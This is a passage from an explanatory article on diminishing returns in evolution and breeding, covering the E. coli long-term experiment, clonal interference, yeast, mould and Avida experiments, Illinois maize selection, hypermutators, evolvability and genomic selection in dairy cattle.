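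Tracking the effects of individual mutations can help separate the two explanations. Couce and colleagues found that 13% of the mutations they compared had a significantly different effect in at least one evolved strain than in the ancestor. Some switched between harmful and beneficial, so as the LTEE bacteria have used up useful mutations, they have also changed which mutations are useful.

### Competition between useful mutations

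The bacteria in the LTEE do not exchange genes, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells cannot come together in one descendant. Their lineages compete until one displaces the other, and the losing mutation disappears unless it arises again in the winning lineage. Biologists call this clonal interference.

Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026), in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, use a formula by Desai and Fisher for the speed of adaptation when many beneficial mutations compete. Suppose that every beneficial mutation has the same benefit *s*, that such mutations arise at a rate *U* per cell per generation, and that the population size is *N*. The gain in fitness per generation is then about

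*v* = *s*² × [2 ln(*Ns*) − ln(*s*/*U*)] ÷ [ln(*s*/*U*)]²

The population size and the mutation rate appear only inside logarithms. The table shows the consequences for a population of 33 million, the effective size Wiser uses for the LTEE. The other starting values, a benefit of 1% and one beneficial mutation per million cells per generation, are illustrative.

| Change | Gain per 1,000 generations | Multiple of the starting speed |
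|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 10 times the population | 2.5% | 1.3 |
| 100 times the population | 3.0% | 1.6 |
| 10 times the mutation rate | 3.9% | 2.0 |
| Twice the benefit | 6.9% | 3.6 |

A population 100 times larger produces 100 times as many mutations, but adapts only about 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the benefit of each mutation speeds up adaptation far more. The LTEE's hypermutators also gain little from extra mutations. They adapt faster than the other populations, but far less than 100 times as fast.

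If beneficial mutations were so rare that they never competed, the speed would be 2*NUs*², which is the number of new beneficial mutations per generation (*NU*), times the chance that each one spreads (2*s*), times the gain from each (*s*). Doubling the population would then double the speed. With the starting values in the table, this formula gives a speed about 350 times that given by the formula for competing mutations. Competition therefore eliminates more than 99% of the mutations that would otherwise have spread.

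Clonal interference lowers the rate of adaptation, *v*, but does not by itself make *v* decline over time. If the supply and benefits of mutations stay the same, *v* stays constant and fitness rises linearly.

*How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory* (Boffi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to separate the effects of interactions between genes from those of competition. The model is adapted from the physics of disordered magnets (spin glasses). It has 1,000 genes, each of which has its own effect on fitness and interacts at random with about 5% of the others. The simulated populations follow the LTEE's daily cycle of growth and dilution.

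Stronger interactions made fitness approach its limit more slowly, whether or not there was much clonal interference. Each mutation that spread created more new opportunities but brought less progress. When interactions were strong, adding clonal interference did not change the shape of the fitness curve.

None of these simulations produced an exponent as low as the LTEE's. Boffi and colleagues suggest that the interactions between real genes may have a structure that random pairings lack. Their results support the idea that interactions slow the gains, but don't explain why the gains slowed so much in the LTEE.

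### Counting the mutations

Benjamin Good and Michael Desai raised the strongest objection to inferring a cause from the fitness curve. In *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, they fitted the curve with a model without epistasis, in which each mutation's benefit never changes but the bacteria can use it only once. Mutations with large benefits spread first, and if a huge number with small benefits remain, fitness growth slows as it does in the LTEE.

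A model at the opposite extreme can also reproduce the curve. It assigns every combination of genes a random fitness, so knowing a mutation's effect in one bacterium barely helps predict its effect in another.

DNA sequences can help distinguish between the models, which predict different numbers of mutations. After 40,000 generations, bacteria from the populations with normal mutation rates carried about 60 mutations. Good and Desai estimate that fewer than 30 of these were neutral, which would mean most were beneficial. Roughly half of the mutations appeared after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising much more slowly.

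If the bacteria could use each mutation only once and mutations did not interact, mutations should have accumulated at a steady rate, but the rate fell after generation 10,000. If fitness were random, mutations should have almost stopped spreading early on, but they did not. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski's model, which assumes diminishing returns, fits better. It predicts that the number of mutations grows roughly as the square root of time, which is close to the data, though it gives slightly too few mutations early on and too many later.

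In its original form, that model also requires an implausibly high rate of beneficial mutations. To match the data, mutations that raise fitness by more than 1% would have to arise at over a quarter of the rate of all point mutations (changes to a single letter of DNA). Good and Desai got a more realistic rate by excluding mutations with very large benefits, but the small errors in the mutation count remained.

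Wiser reports a larger mismatch. The model predicts that about 13 beneficial mutations spread in the first 20,000 generations, but sequencing had found 45 to 50 mutations in each of two populations. Wiser suspects that many of the extra mutations are insertions and deletions that arise unusually often and have little or no effect on fitness.

Good and Desai then tried a simpler description. They left the first 10,000 generations unexplained and assumed that the supply and benefits of mutations stayed constant after that. Under these assumptions, each thousand generations adds about 0.2% to fitness and about 1.1 mutations to the genome. The description fits the later data almost as well as diminishing returns do, and equally well if the comparison starts at generation 15,000.

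The 2015 competitions did not show whether the gains had stopped shrinking or would keep shrinking forever, and the two possibilities imply very different futures. A steady rate of improvement cannot last indefinitely, because after 2.5 billion generations it would produce bacteria that double in less than a second. But it could last far longer than the experiment has so far.

### One function at a time

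Kim and colleagues suggest why evolution might have two phases. They model an organism with two functions, such as taking in nutrients and making proteins. Each function has a best possible state, and each mutation affects only one function. Halving a function's distance from its best state halves both the number of beneficial mutations left and the benefit of each, so depletion and diminishing returns happen together. If beneficial mutations are rare enough not to compete, the function then improves a quarter as fast as before, and its contribution to fitness rises an eighth as fast.

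With clonal interference, the functions also slow each other's improvement. If mutations in one function bring much larger benefits, their carriers displace the carriers of mutations in the other function, so that other function hardly improves. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on *E. coli* with defective protein-making machinery, in which natural selection sometimes failed to improve the machinery even though helpful mutations were available.

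As the leading function gets closer to its best state, mutations that improve it bring smaller benefits, until mutations in the neglected function can compete. From then on both functions improve, and the ratio between their remaining shortfalls stays constant. The theory therefore predicts two phases in genome evolution, and Kim and colleagues find support for this in DNA data from the LTEE. If they are right, part of the early burst came from improving the functions where the gains were largest, so its speed is a poor guide to later progress.

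The model assumes a best possible state, so it predicts that fitness will approach a ceiling. Nobody has detected a ceiling in the LTEE, but the model may still explain the change from one phase to the next if the ceiling is far enough away.

### Which causes apply to other kinds of search?

Part of the slowdown comes from the limited glucose in each flask. Fitter bacteria finish it sooner, which leaves a faster-growing mutant less time to outgrow the rest. Baake, González Casanova and colleagues call this the runtime effect in *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (2018).

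Suppose every beneficial mutation adds the same amount to the growth rate. When the bacteria grow twice as fast, the food lasts half as long, so a mutation's advantage over a day halves, and so does its chance of spreading. The rate of improvement is therefore inversely proportional to fitness, and fitness grows as the square root of time. The shorter growing time alone would give an exponent of 0.5, but the measured exponent is about 0.1, so most of the slowdown must have another cause.

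Clonal interference depends on organisms reproducing asexually. In the model of Kim and colleagues, once mutations in the two functions can recombine freely, neither function holds the other back. People who can copy and combine each other's improvements also avoid much of this waste, but AI researchers in rival laboratories may still duplicate work.

Shrinking benefits also slow natural selection more than they would slow an engineer. In the derivation of the power law, the speed of adaptation depends on *s*² because a smaller benefit both adds less and spreads more slowly. An engineer who finds a small improvement can adopt it at once. If improvements shrank exactly as in the LTEE, with *g* = 6, but the engineer found them at a constant rate and adopted every one, the speed would depend on *s* instead of *s*², and the exponent would be 1/*g* instead of 1/(2*g*). Ten times as much time would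 then multiply performance by about 1.47 instead of 1.21, so returns would still diminish, but less steeply.

Depletion and bottlenecks do not depend on cells or natural selection. Large improvements may run out first in any search, and any system that works in several steps can have a bottleneck. But how much a bottleneck slows progress depends on whether the search can target it. Mutations occur regardless of which enzyme is limiting, whereas a designer who knows the limiting enzyme can improve it next. In the two-enzyme model, doubling each enzyme in turn doubles the flow every two steps, with no slowdown. This works only while nothing else limits the flow. Johnson and colleagues' version of the model has an extra constant in the denominator, which caps the flow however good the two enzymes become.

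## Do other experiments and breeding programmes slow down too?

Gains also slow in yeast, a mould and most populations of evolving computer programs, though not always along a power law. This is evidence that the LTEE's slowdown isn't peculiar to the single bacterial strain it began with or the unchanging food it has used since. Some breeding programmes, however, have improved crops and livestock at a nearly steady rate for decades. Breeders also record how strongly they select, so they can measure improvement per unit of selection as well as per generation.

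### Yeast and mould

*Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes the longest evolution experiment in yeast. The experiment began with 270 populations of baker's yeast in three combinations of food and temperature, and 205 of them reached 10,000 generations without contamination or handling errors. The daily dilutions and fitness competitions followed the same plan as in the LTEE, but in two of the environments the yeast went through ten generations a day.

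In most populations, fitness rose quickly for a few hundred generations and then more slowly. The main exceptions were some diploids, which have two sets of chromosomes. They improved slowly and steadily before a sudden jump.

Six populations ended up much fitter than the rest because they fixed an inherited defect more completely. The ancestral strain had a broken gene, ADE2, so it could not make adenine (a building block of DNA) and accumulated a toxic by-product. In most populations, a mutation broke another gene earlier in the same pathway, which stopped the by-product from building up but left them unable to make adenine. In the six, a mutation repaired ADE2 itself, which solved both problems. Many different mutations can break the earlier genes, but only a mutation at one site can repair ADE2. Once an earlier gene was broken, a population would have needed two rare mutations to repair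 both genes, one of them probably harmful on its own, and no population acquired both in 10,000 generations.

N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, kept ten populations of a yeast distantly related to baker's yeast in one of the same environments for 10,000 generations. All ten became fitter, but they gained less than baker's yeast even though they started out less fit. So a less fit species does not always improve faster than a fitter one. The researchers suspect that baker's yeast had more ways to adapt to the low-oxygen wells because it is better at fermentation.

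Improvement stopped much sooner in the mould *Aspergillus nidulans*. *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus* (Schoustra, Bataillon and colleagues, 2009) followed 118 lineages for 800 generations and measured fitness by how wide a colony grew in five days. The founding strain carried a mutation that protected it from a fungicide but greatly slowed its growth when the fungicide was absent. The researchers estimated that the average lineage acquired only 2.2 beneficial mutations, each with a smaller benefit than the one before. Most lineages had stopped improving by about generation 500.

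Making the populations a hundred times larger increased their average fitness gain by only about a quarter. The researchers moved about 50,000 cell nuclei to fresh food at each transfer in half of the lineages and about 500 in the others. The larger populations gained 48% in fitness on average and the smaller ones 38%.

The lineages stopped improving at different fitness levels, which suggests that many had reached a point where no single mutation could improve them further. But 300 flat generations are weak evidence of a permanent limit. The LTEE's power law rises by only 3.5% between generations 500 and 800, which could easily be mistaken for a plateau.

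### Evolving computer programs

Computer programs can evolve for far longer than living organisms in the laboratory. Wiser and colleagues used a system called Avida, in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. A program's fitness is the number of copies it makes in a given time, relative to the ancestor. They ran 20 populations in each of three environments.

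In the simplest environment, programs could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently. Their fitness rose by about 320% over a million generations, and a power law fitted the curve better than a hyperbola did.

In the most complex environment, programs could also gain processing time by performing any of 77 logical operations, each of which doubled their speed. A power law again fitted better over 200,000 generations, but Wiser fitted it to the logarithm of fitness, which is roughly the number of operations a program can perform, so this result is less similar to the earlier one than it sounds. Under this power law, each new operation takes longer to evolve than the last, but the wait grows by an ever smaller factor, while each operation still doubles the speed of reproduction. The speed of reproduction, which is the closer match to fitness in the LTEE, therefore eventually accelerates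 even though new operations evolve more and more slowly.

The third environment rewarded only nine operations, some with very large rewards. By the end, 16 of the 20 populations had fitness values consistent with having learned all nine, and were more than 33 million times as fit as their ancestor. Populations almost stopped improving after that because the researchers had chosen to reward so few operations, and a hyperbola fitted better than a power law. More efficient copying could still raise fitness, but only slightly compared with learning an operation. Wiser would expect fitness to follow a power law once all nine had been learned.

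In the other two environments, apparent plateaus disappeared when Wiser extended the graphs to later generations. Earlier Avida studies had usually stopped before 15,000 generations, and some researchers had concluded that their populations were approaching a peak. When fitted to only the first 40% of each run, though, the power law overestimated later improvement and the hyperbola underestimated it.

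### Starting from different levels of fitness

Researchers can also test for slowing by starting populations at different levels of fitness and comparing their gains. In *The rule of declining adaptability in microbial evolution experiments*, Couce and Tenaillon (2015) reanalysed five such studies of bacteria, yeast and viruses that infect bacteria, and found that the less fit strains gained more in all five. The 2023 review by Johnson and colleagues reports the same pattern in later work, including yeast strains that differ by tens of thousands of mutations.

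The relationship was weakest among 187 yeast strains that each lacked one gene, where initial fitness explained only a third of the variation in gains. Many of the strains in these studies started with harmful mutations, so part of their extra gain came from making up for that damage. That may be easier than improving a healthy cell, so gains may shrink more slowly in a population that starts out healthy than these studies suggest.

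Couce and Tenaillon show that their fitted lines, if extended, imply a ceiling on fitness. For example, if log fitness rises by 0.10 in the first period and each later gain is a fifth smaller than the last (0.08, 0.064 and so on), the total gain approaches 0.5. But they warn that the ceiling's height depends on how populations behave when differences in fitness are too small to measure well. Gains shrank during the studies, which lasted only 240 to 640 generations, too short a time to show whether gains eventually stop.

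### The breeder's equation

None of these experiments measured how much selection the populations underwent, but breeders can, because they choose the parents. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives the standard formula for one generation, known as the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

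Suppose a flock of chickens averages 2,000 g and the breeder chooses parents that average 2,200 g. The selection differential is 200 g. With a heritability of 0.25, the response is 50 g, so the next generation averages 2,050 g. After ten such generations, the selection differentials add up to 2,000 g and the flock's average has risen by 500 g.

Now suppose the heritability falls to 0.125, and the breeder doubles the selection differential to 400 g. The flock still gains 50 g per generation, so a graph of weight against generations remains a straight line. But the second 500 g takes 4,000 g of selection, twice as much as the first.

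A graph of total response against total selection differential shows this drop in returns as a falling slope. The slope, called the realized heritability, is the improvement gained per unit of selection. *Changes in Susceptibility to Urethane-Induced Lung Tumours Produced by Selective Breeding* plots the results of a mouse experiment this way because the selection differential varied considerably between generations.

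The selection differential still doesn't measure the breeder's workload. To get ten parents, a breeder who keeps the best half must measure 20 animals, while one who keeps the best tenth must measure 100. Measuring five times as many animals only slightly more than doubles the selection differential, as the figures for the two herds in the first section show.

### A century of selection on maize

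In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. He started four lines, selected for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein, with one generation a year. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, the original population contained 4–6% oil and 8–12% protein. After 100 generations, the high-oil line had reached 20% oil and the low-oil line 1%, while the high-protein line had reached 32% protein and the low-protein line 4%.

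*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that the high-oil line gained 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation over the first nine generations and 0.16 from generation 59 to 100. The early figure is uncertain enough that the rate may not have fallen.

Realized heritability, the return per unit of selection, fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. By the breeder's equation, the selection differential must have risen from about 0.44 to about 2 points per generation.

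The breeders kept roughly one ear in five for most of the experiment, so they did not become much choosier. But Dudley cites early results showing that selection for high oil made the ears vary more. The best fifth therefore stood further above the average, which probably explains much of the rise in the selection differential.

How much the returns diminished depends on the measure. The gain per generation, or per ear tested, fell by about a quarter at most. The gain per unit of selection fell to about a sixth of what it had been. The gain as a proportion of the oil already in the kernel fell from nearly 5% per generation at the start to about 0.7% at generation 100.

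The number of generations is also a poor guide to how much a different programme will change a trait. *Illinois chemical strains*, by Leng and Woodworth, reports that the high-oil line contained 15.36% oil in its 50th generation. *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* reports that Chinese breeders raised the oil content of a different maize population from 4.71% to 15.55% in only 18 cycles of selection.

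### Selection on animals

Meat chickens have also kept improving. Hill describes trials that raised modern birds alongside a strain preserved from 1957. At eight weeks, birds from the 1991 stock weighed 2.32 kg more than the 1957 strain, and birds from the 2001 stock weighed 3.14 kg more. The gain averaged 68 g a year up to 1991 and 82 g a year over the next decade, but as a percentage of body weight it fell from about 4% a year to about 2%. The trials did not record the selection differentials, so we can't tell from them whether the return per unit of selection changed.

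That return fell in a long experiment on mice. According to *Turning Observed Founder Alleles into Expected Relationships in an Intercross Population*, the realized heritability of body weight dropped from 0.32 in the first ten generations to 0.08 in generations 61 to 70. But selection can keep producing large changes for a long time. *Genomic characterization of the world’s longest selection experiment in mouse* reports that after more than 140 generations, mice selected for body mass weighed almost three times as much as unselected mice.

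### Why sexual populations keep responding

The LTEE's populations began with almost no genetic variation, so useful mutations had to arise during the experiment. A sexual population can start with thousands of useful variants scattered among its members, and breeding can combine these variants in the same individual.

Suppose that 50 genes affect oil content equally and independently, and that the helpful version of each makes up 20% of the copies in the population. Every plant has two copies of each gene, or 100 in all, so the average plant has 20 helpful copies, with a standard deviation of 4. A plant with all 100 would be 20 standard deviations above the average. Such a plant would never appear by chance, but repeated selection and crossing can get close to it without new mutations.

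These numbers are roughly realistic for the Illinois maize. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines, each accounting for at most 2% of it. Dudley estimates that the helpful versions had a frequency of about 20% in the original population.

The size of the population determines how long this variation lasts. In a small population, some helpful variants disappear because the few chosen parents happen not to pass them on. If *N*ₑ is the effective population size (roughly, the number of parents that contribute equally), chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*ₑ) of the variation in each generation. If nothing else changes the variation, the response shrinks by the same fraction each time, and the responses add up to

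total response = 2*N*ₑ × first response

With 20 effective parents, the total response is 40 times the first generation's, and the response per generation halves in about 27 generations. With 500, the total is 1,000 times the first generation's, and halving takes nearly 700 generations. Hill explains that this formula assumes a vast number of genes with tiny effects, so selection itself uses up very little of the variation.

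New mutations can extend the response beyond this limit. Dudley reports that inbreeding in the maize lines had passed 0.8 by generation 70, so chance should have removed more than 80% of the original variation. That corresponds to an effective population size of at most about 22, which under the formula limits the high-oil line's total gain to about 10 percentage points. But in side-by-side trials, the line had gained nearly 18 points by generation 100.

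This rough calculation agrees with work cited by Hill, which found that most of the response came from the original variation and that newer mutations must have supplied some of it. Dudley thinks interactions between genes may also have helped. When researchers selected flour beetles for heavier pupae, pupal weight increased constantly over 130 generations. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that new mutations best explained why variation remained.

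### Where improvement stopped

Other breeding experiments have reached a limit much sooner. In 1993 researchers began selecting mice for how far they ran on a wheel, breeding from the best male and female runners in each family. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* reports that the selected lines reached a limit after about 22 generations.

Selection experiments have often found genetic variation remaining at such limits, so the mice had not necessarily run out of it. Hill suggests that one way this can happen is for a population to vary in every individual trait but lack variation in the combination of traits that selection favours.

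Crossing two lines that have reached a limit sometimes restarts progress. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* describes an earlier experiment on nest-building in mice, in which hybrids exceeded the limit after ten generations of renewed selection. The same method failed with the running mice.

| System | What improved | Duration | Shape of the curve | Ceiling seen? |
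|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (LTEE) | Growth on scarce glucose | 60,000 generations | Slowing power law | No |
| Baker's yeast | Growth in three environments | 10,000 generations | Mostly fast, then slow | No |
| Mould | Colony growth | 800 generations | A few shrinking steps | Apparent, by about generation 500 |
| Programs, no tasks | Copying speed | 1,000,000 generations | Slowing power law | No |
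| Programs, 77 tasks | Tasks and copying speed | 200,000 generations | Power law in log fitness | No |
| Programs, 9 tasks | Tasks and copying speed | 200,000 generations | Hyperbola in log fitness | Nearly, once all tasks were learned |
| High-oil maize | Oil content | 106 generations | Nearly steady per generation, slowing per unit of selection | Not by 2005 |
| Low-oil maize | Reduction in oil content | Over 80 generations | Flat after generation 76 | Yes, near zero |
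| Meat chickens | Weight at eight weeks | 44 years | Nearly steady in grams per year | No |
| Running mice | Distance run | Since 1993 | Flat after about 22 generations | Yes |

Some of these limits were predictable from the goals. Oil content cannot fall below zero, and progress on a list of nine tasks stops once all nine are done. In ProAg's *Low-oil Corn Finds New Market in Beer*, Stephen Moose, who leads the Illinois experiment, says the low-oil and low-protein lines ended because their seeds contained too little oil or protein to sprout.

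It is less clear whether high-oil maize has reached a limit. Moose says the researchers stopped growing that line once it was clearly no longer going to improve, but the annual averages in the university's *Data File* (2007) end in 2004, too early to show this. If Moose is right, the line improved almost steadily for more than a century and then reached a limit, with little sign beforehand that it would.

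Flat stretches have been just as misleading. In 1949, Leng and Woodworth noted that the high-protein line, then at 19.45%, had changed little for a number of generations. It later rose well above 25%. *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng 1961) checked 12 predictions made by extending the trend lines and found at least 9 seriously wrong. But Leng predicted the high-oil line's progress very accurately by analysing the physical components of the kernel that determine its oil content.

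## Can evolution speed itself up?

Evolving populations sometimes get better at evolving. In experiments, bacteria have evolved higher mutation rates, beaten fitter rivals that had less room to improve, and evolved a genetic switch that mutates thousands of times faster than the rest of the genome. Most of these changes sped up later progress only slightly or only for one task, and none caused a lasting acceleration. People have sped up evolution more by redesigning selection. For example, cattle breeders raised the yearly improvement in milk yield by 50–100%.

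### Mutating a hundred times as fast

By generation 50,000, six of the twelve LTEE populations had become hypermutators, with mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's. In each, a mutation had disabled a gene that repairs DNA or one that removes molecules that damage it.

A high mutation rate produces far more harmful mutations than helpful ones. The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* estimates that the harmful ones lower fitness by about 1%. The effect is small because the ancestor acquires only about 0.0005 point mutations per cell division. At 100 times that rate, about 95% of new cells still carry no new mutation.

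Hypermutators spread despite this disadvantage because the bacteria do not exchange genes. When a hypermutator produces a very useful mutation, its descendants inherit both that mutation and the broken repair gene. The LTEE website gives an example in which hypermutators make up 0.05% of a population. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next winning mutation, so together they have about a 5% chance of doing so. After 14 winning mutations, a hypermutator is more likely than not to have produced at least one. Once hypermutators make up half the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next winning mutation arises in one of them, so normal cells rarely displace them.

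The higher mutation rate brought a modest benefit. Lenski and colleagues found that the three hypermutator populations they could measure were fitter than all six others at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hypermutators gained an average of 5.9% in fitness and the others 4.7%, so populations with 100 times the mutation rate improved only about 1.2 times as fast. Even this difference depends mostly on one hypermutator population that gained 7.6%, since the other two gained no more than some of the normal populations. The formula for competing mutations predicts a small benefit because its returns to mutation supply are logarithmic.

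*Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* found that hypermutators in a different experiment ended up no fitter than normal bacteria. This may be because their mutation rates fell back towards normal as they evolved.

Hypermutators also accumulate genetic damage. In *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains*, Couce, Caudwell and colleagues (2017) tested how well selection was still removing harmful mutations from the LTEE's hypermutators by comparing mutations that change a protein, which are often harmful, with silent ones, which don't. In two natural strains that separated more than 20 million years ago, silent mutations were 16.6 times as likely as protein-changing ones, because selection had removed most of the harmful changes. The hypermutators showed much weaker signs of selection, even though their fitness was still rising. When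 a very useful mutation spreads through an asexual population, any harmful mutations in the same genome spread with it.

A large increase in the mutation rate is also hard to repeat. Another hundredfold increase would give the average cell five new point mutations per division. If the same share of them were harmful, they would reduce fitness by more than 60%, up from 1%.

Diminishing returns can reverse an initial increase in the mutation rate. As the available improvements get smaller, avoiding harmful mutations eventually becomes as valuable as finding another useful one. In one LTEE population, two lineages independently cut their mutation rates by about half, which reduced the fitness lost to harmful mutations from about 1% to 0.5%.

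More mutations do not always help, either. The population that was least fit and gained the least in the 2015 test has an unusually active piece of mobile DNA, which inserts copies of itself around the genome. These insertions tend to disrupt genes, and Lenski and colleagues conjecture that this may have left the population with fewer ways to improve.

### Less fit but more evolvable

Lineages can also differ in evolvability, the capacity to produce useful heritable variation, without differing in mutation rate. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived bacteria frozen at generation 500 of one LTEE population. Some belonged to the lineage that later took over the population, and others to lineages that later died out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had persisted,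 the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations.

To find out whether the winners had been lucky, the researchers replayed this part of the experiment. They took two strains of each kind, started ten populations from each strain, and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations. By the end, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than the losers'. The two kinds had similar mutation rates. Four sequenced descendants of the winners had gained 16 mutations in total, and four descendants of the losers had gained 15.

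Part of the explanation is a gene called *spoT*, which controls the activity of many other genes. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 bacteria tested from the winners' replays and in none of the 20 from the losers' replays. When the researchers put a *spoT* mutation from the LTEE into strains of both kinds, it greatly helped a winner but had no significant effect in a loser. The losers had an early mutation in another gene, *topA*, that removed most or all of the benefit of changing *spoT*. The winners also had a *topA* mutation, but theirs left the benefit intact.

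The winners could still make a large improvement that the losers no longer could, but they could make it only once. They had not evolved a better way of searching for improvements. Woods and colleagues expect similar cases in other large asexual populations where mutations interact strongly, so this kind of selection can happen repeatedly. But winning one such contest does not by itself make the next improvement come faster.

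### A switch that mutates faster

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) produced bacteria that had become more likely to acquire particular mutations. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has two forms in still liquid. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface, while the other makes none and grows within the mat. In the experiment, changing from one form to the other required a new mutation.

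The researchers made lineages switch back and forth between the forms. They started each culture from a single colony of one form and gave it three or six days to produce the other. If a lineage failed, it went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced it. This favoured lineages that could reliably produce the mutation they needed next.

There were four groups of eight lineages. One group died out, and two became hypermutators, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times the normal rate across the genome. In the fourth, a short stretch of one gene came to mutate about 10,000 times as fast as before, while the rest of the genome kept its normal rate.

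This stretch contains a sequence of seven DNA letters. Cells translate genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the sequence shifts how the rest of the gene is read and disables it. The cell then starts making cellulose, and descendants that lose the extra copy stop making it. When a cell copies its DNA, the strands can slip at repeated sequences, adding or removing a copy, and more repeats make slipping more likely. The first extra copy raised the rate of such mutations about 150-fold, and strains with five extra copies had more than 10,000 times the ancestor's rate. Mutations in this sequence coincided with a fall in the share of lineages going extinct per switch, from 26% to 10%.

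The switch evolved without foresight. Before it took over, the gene had accumulated 24 mutations, each of which gave the cells the form they needed at the time. Some made the cells use the gene more heavily, until its activity was 30 times the original level. Heavy use also makes DNA more likely to mutate, so these changes made the repeats more likely to arise.

The improvement could continue under harder conditions. The researchers started 32 new lineages from a strain with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller, and allowed only one day for each switch. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

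This comes closer to reinvestment than anything in the LTEE because each added repeat makes it easier to add more. But the process slows once a lineage can switch reliably enough to survive. Under the easier conditions of the original experiment, every lineage that gained extra copies eventually went back to one copy.

The switch also helped lineages acquire other useful mutations. When mat-forming bacteria changed form through the repeats, 21% of the changes came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of changes that happened in other ways. Two of these mutations together raised the fitness of the mat-forming bacteria by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues think cells that switch early have more time to spread other improvements.

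The gain therefore helped later adaptation, but the switch only helps with a change the bacteria have had to make many times before. Barnett and colleagues call their selection procedure contrived because it strictly enforced competition between lineages. They expect the closest natural equivalent to be in disease-causing bacteria, which repeatedly have to survive the immune system.

A more general form of evolvability can arise in proteins. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment that put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new colour. The strong selection had produced versions that folded and tolerated mutations better, and these evolved the new colour faster. This kind of gain probably has a limit, because a protein that already folds almost perfectly has little left to improve.

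### A new source of food

A population whose improvement is slowing can also speed up again by finding something new to improve. The LTEE flasks contain plenty of citrate, added to bind iron, but most *E. coli* cannot feed on it when oxygen is present because they cannot bring it into the cell. One of the twelve populations began growing on citrate after about 31,000 generations (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020, *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment*). A DNA duplication had activated a previously silent gene for a protein that transports citrate into the cell.

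The duplication's benefit depended at least partly on an earlier mutation that changed the enzyme citrate synthase. That mutation helped the lineage use acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose, and also happened to prepare the cells for growth on citrate.

The general slowdown also helped the citrate eaters. A new ability usually works badly at first, so lineages with more useful mutations can easily displace the bacteria that have it. By generation 31,000, such mutations had become rarer, which gave the citrate eaters time to establish themselves. The other eleven populations had not evolved the ability to eat citrate by generation 70,000.

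The fitness ratio cannot measure this gain properly because it depends on the citrate eaters' starting share of the population. Suppose that the glucose in a flask supports a 100-fold increase in the total number of cells, and that the citrate supports three times as many additional cells as the glucose does. Suppose also that citrate eaters grow as well on glucose as the ancestor, and that there is enough time to use up all the food. If citrate eaters make up 10% of the starting mixture, their fitness ratio is 1.75. At 50% it is 1.42, and at 90% it is 1.32. The ratio falls because more citrate eaters share the same amount of citrate, even though their ability to use it is unchanged.

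Growth on citrate made the population several times larger, so the population produced more mutations. That should speed up later evolution only slightly, since by the earlier formula a population ten times larger evolves only about 1.3 times as fast.

The new ability did not lead to rapid, reliable improvement either. Blount and colleagues let 12 populations of citrate eaters evolve for 2,500 generations in flasks containing only citrate. All of them evolved to grow better, but only two showed convincing gains in competitive fitness. Some of the evolved strains were less fit than their ancestors in the same flasks, and many cells died. Growth on citrate was therefore a single large step that made new improvements possible, but there is no evidence that it made the bacteria better at evolving them.

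### Choosing cattle by their DNA

Milk yields were already rising before breeders began choosing cattle by their DNA. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports an almost straight-line rise from 6,309 kg a year in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004, or about 125 kg more each year. Bulls produce no milk, so breeders had to wait for a bull's daughters to grow up and give milk before they could judge him.

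Genomic selection avoids this wait. Breeders compare the DNA of many animals with milk records to estimate the effects of thousands of genetic markers. They can then predict a newborn calf's value by adding up the effects of its markers. The United States released its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009.

In *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle*, García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) found that the average age of a breeding bull's father at the bull's birth fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. The mother's average age fell from about four years to nearly two and a half.

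The yearly gain is the response from the breeder's equation divided by the generation length in years. For milk, fat and protein, the yearly genetic gain rose by 50–100% while the selection differential changed little, so most of the increase came from shorter generations. Gains rose three- to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and udder health, which have low heritability and on which breeders had previously made almost no progress. For these traits, selection became considerably stronger as well as faster.

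French data show that shorter generations can also bring smaller gains per generation. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls from before and after the change. The last column is the increase in yearly gain divided by the increase in generations per year.

| Breed | Gain per year | Generations per year | Gain per generation |
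|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.50 times | 1.7 times | 0.88 times |
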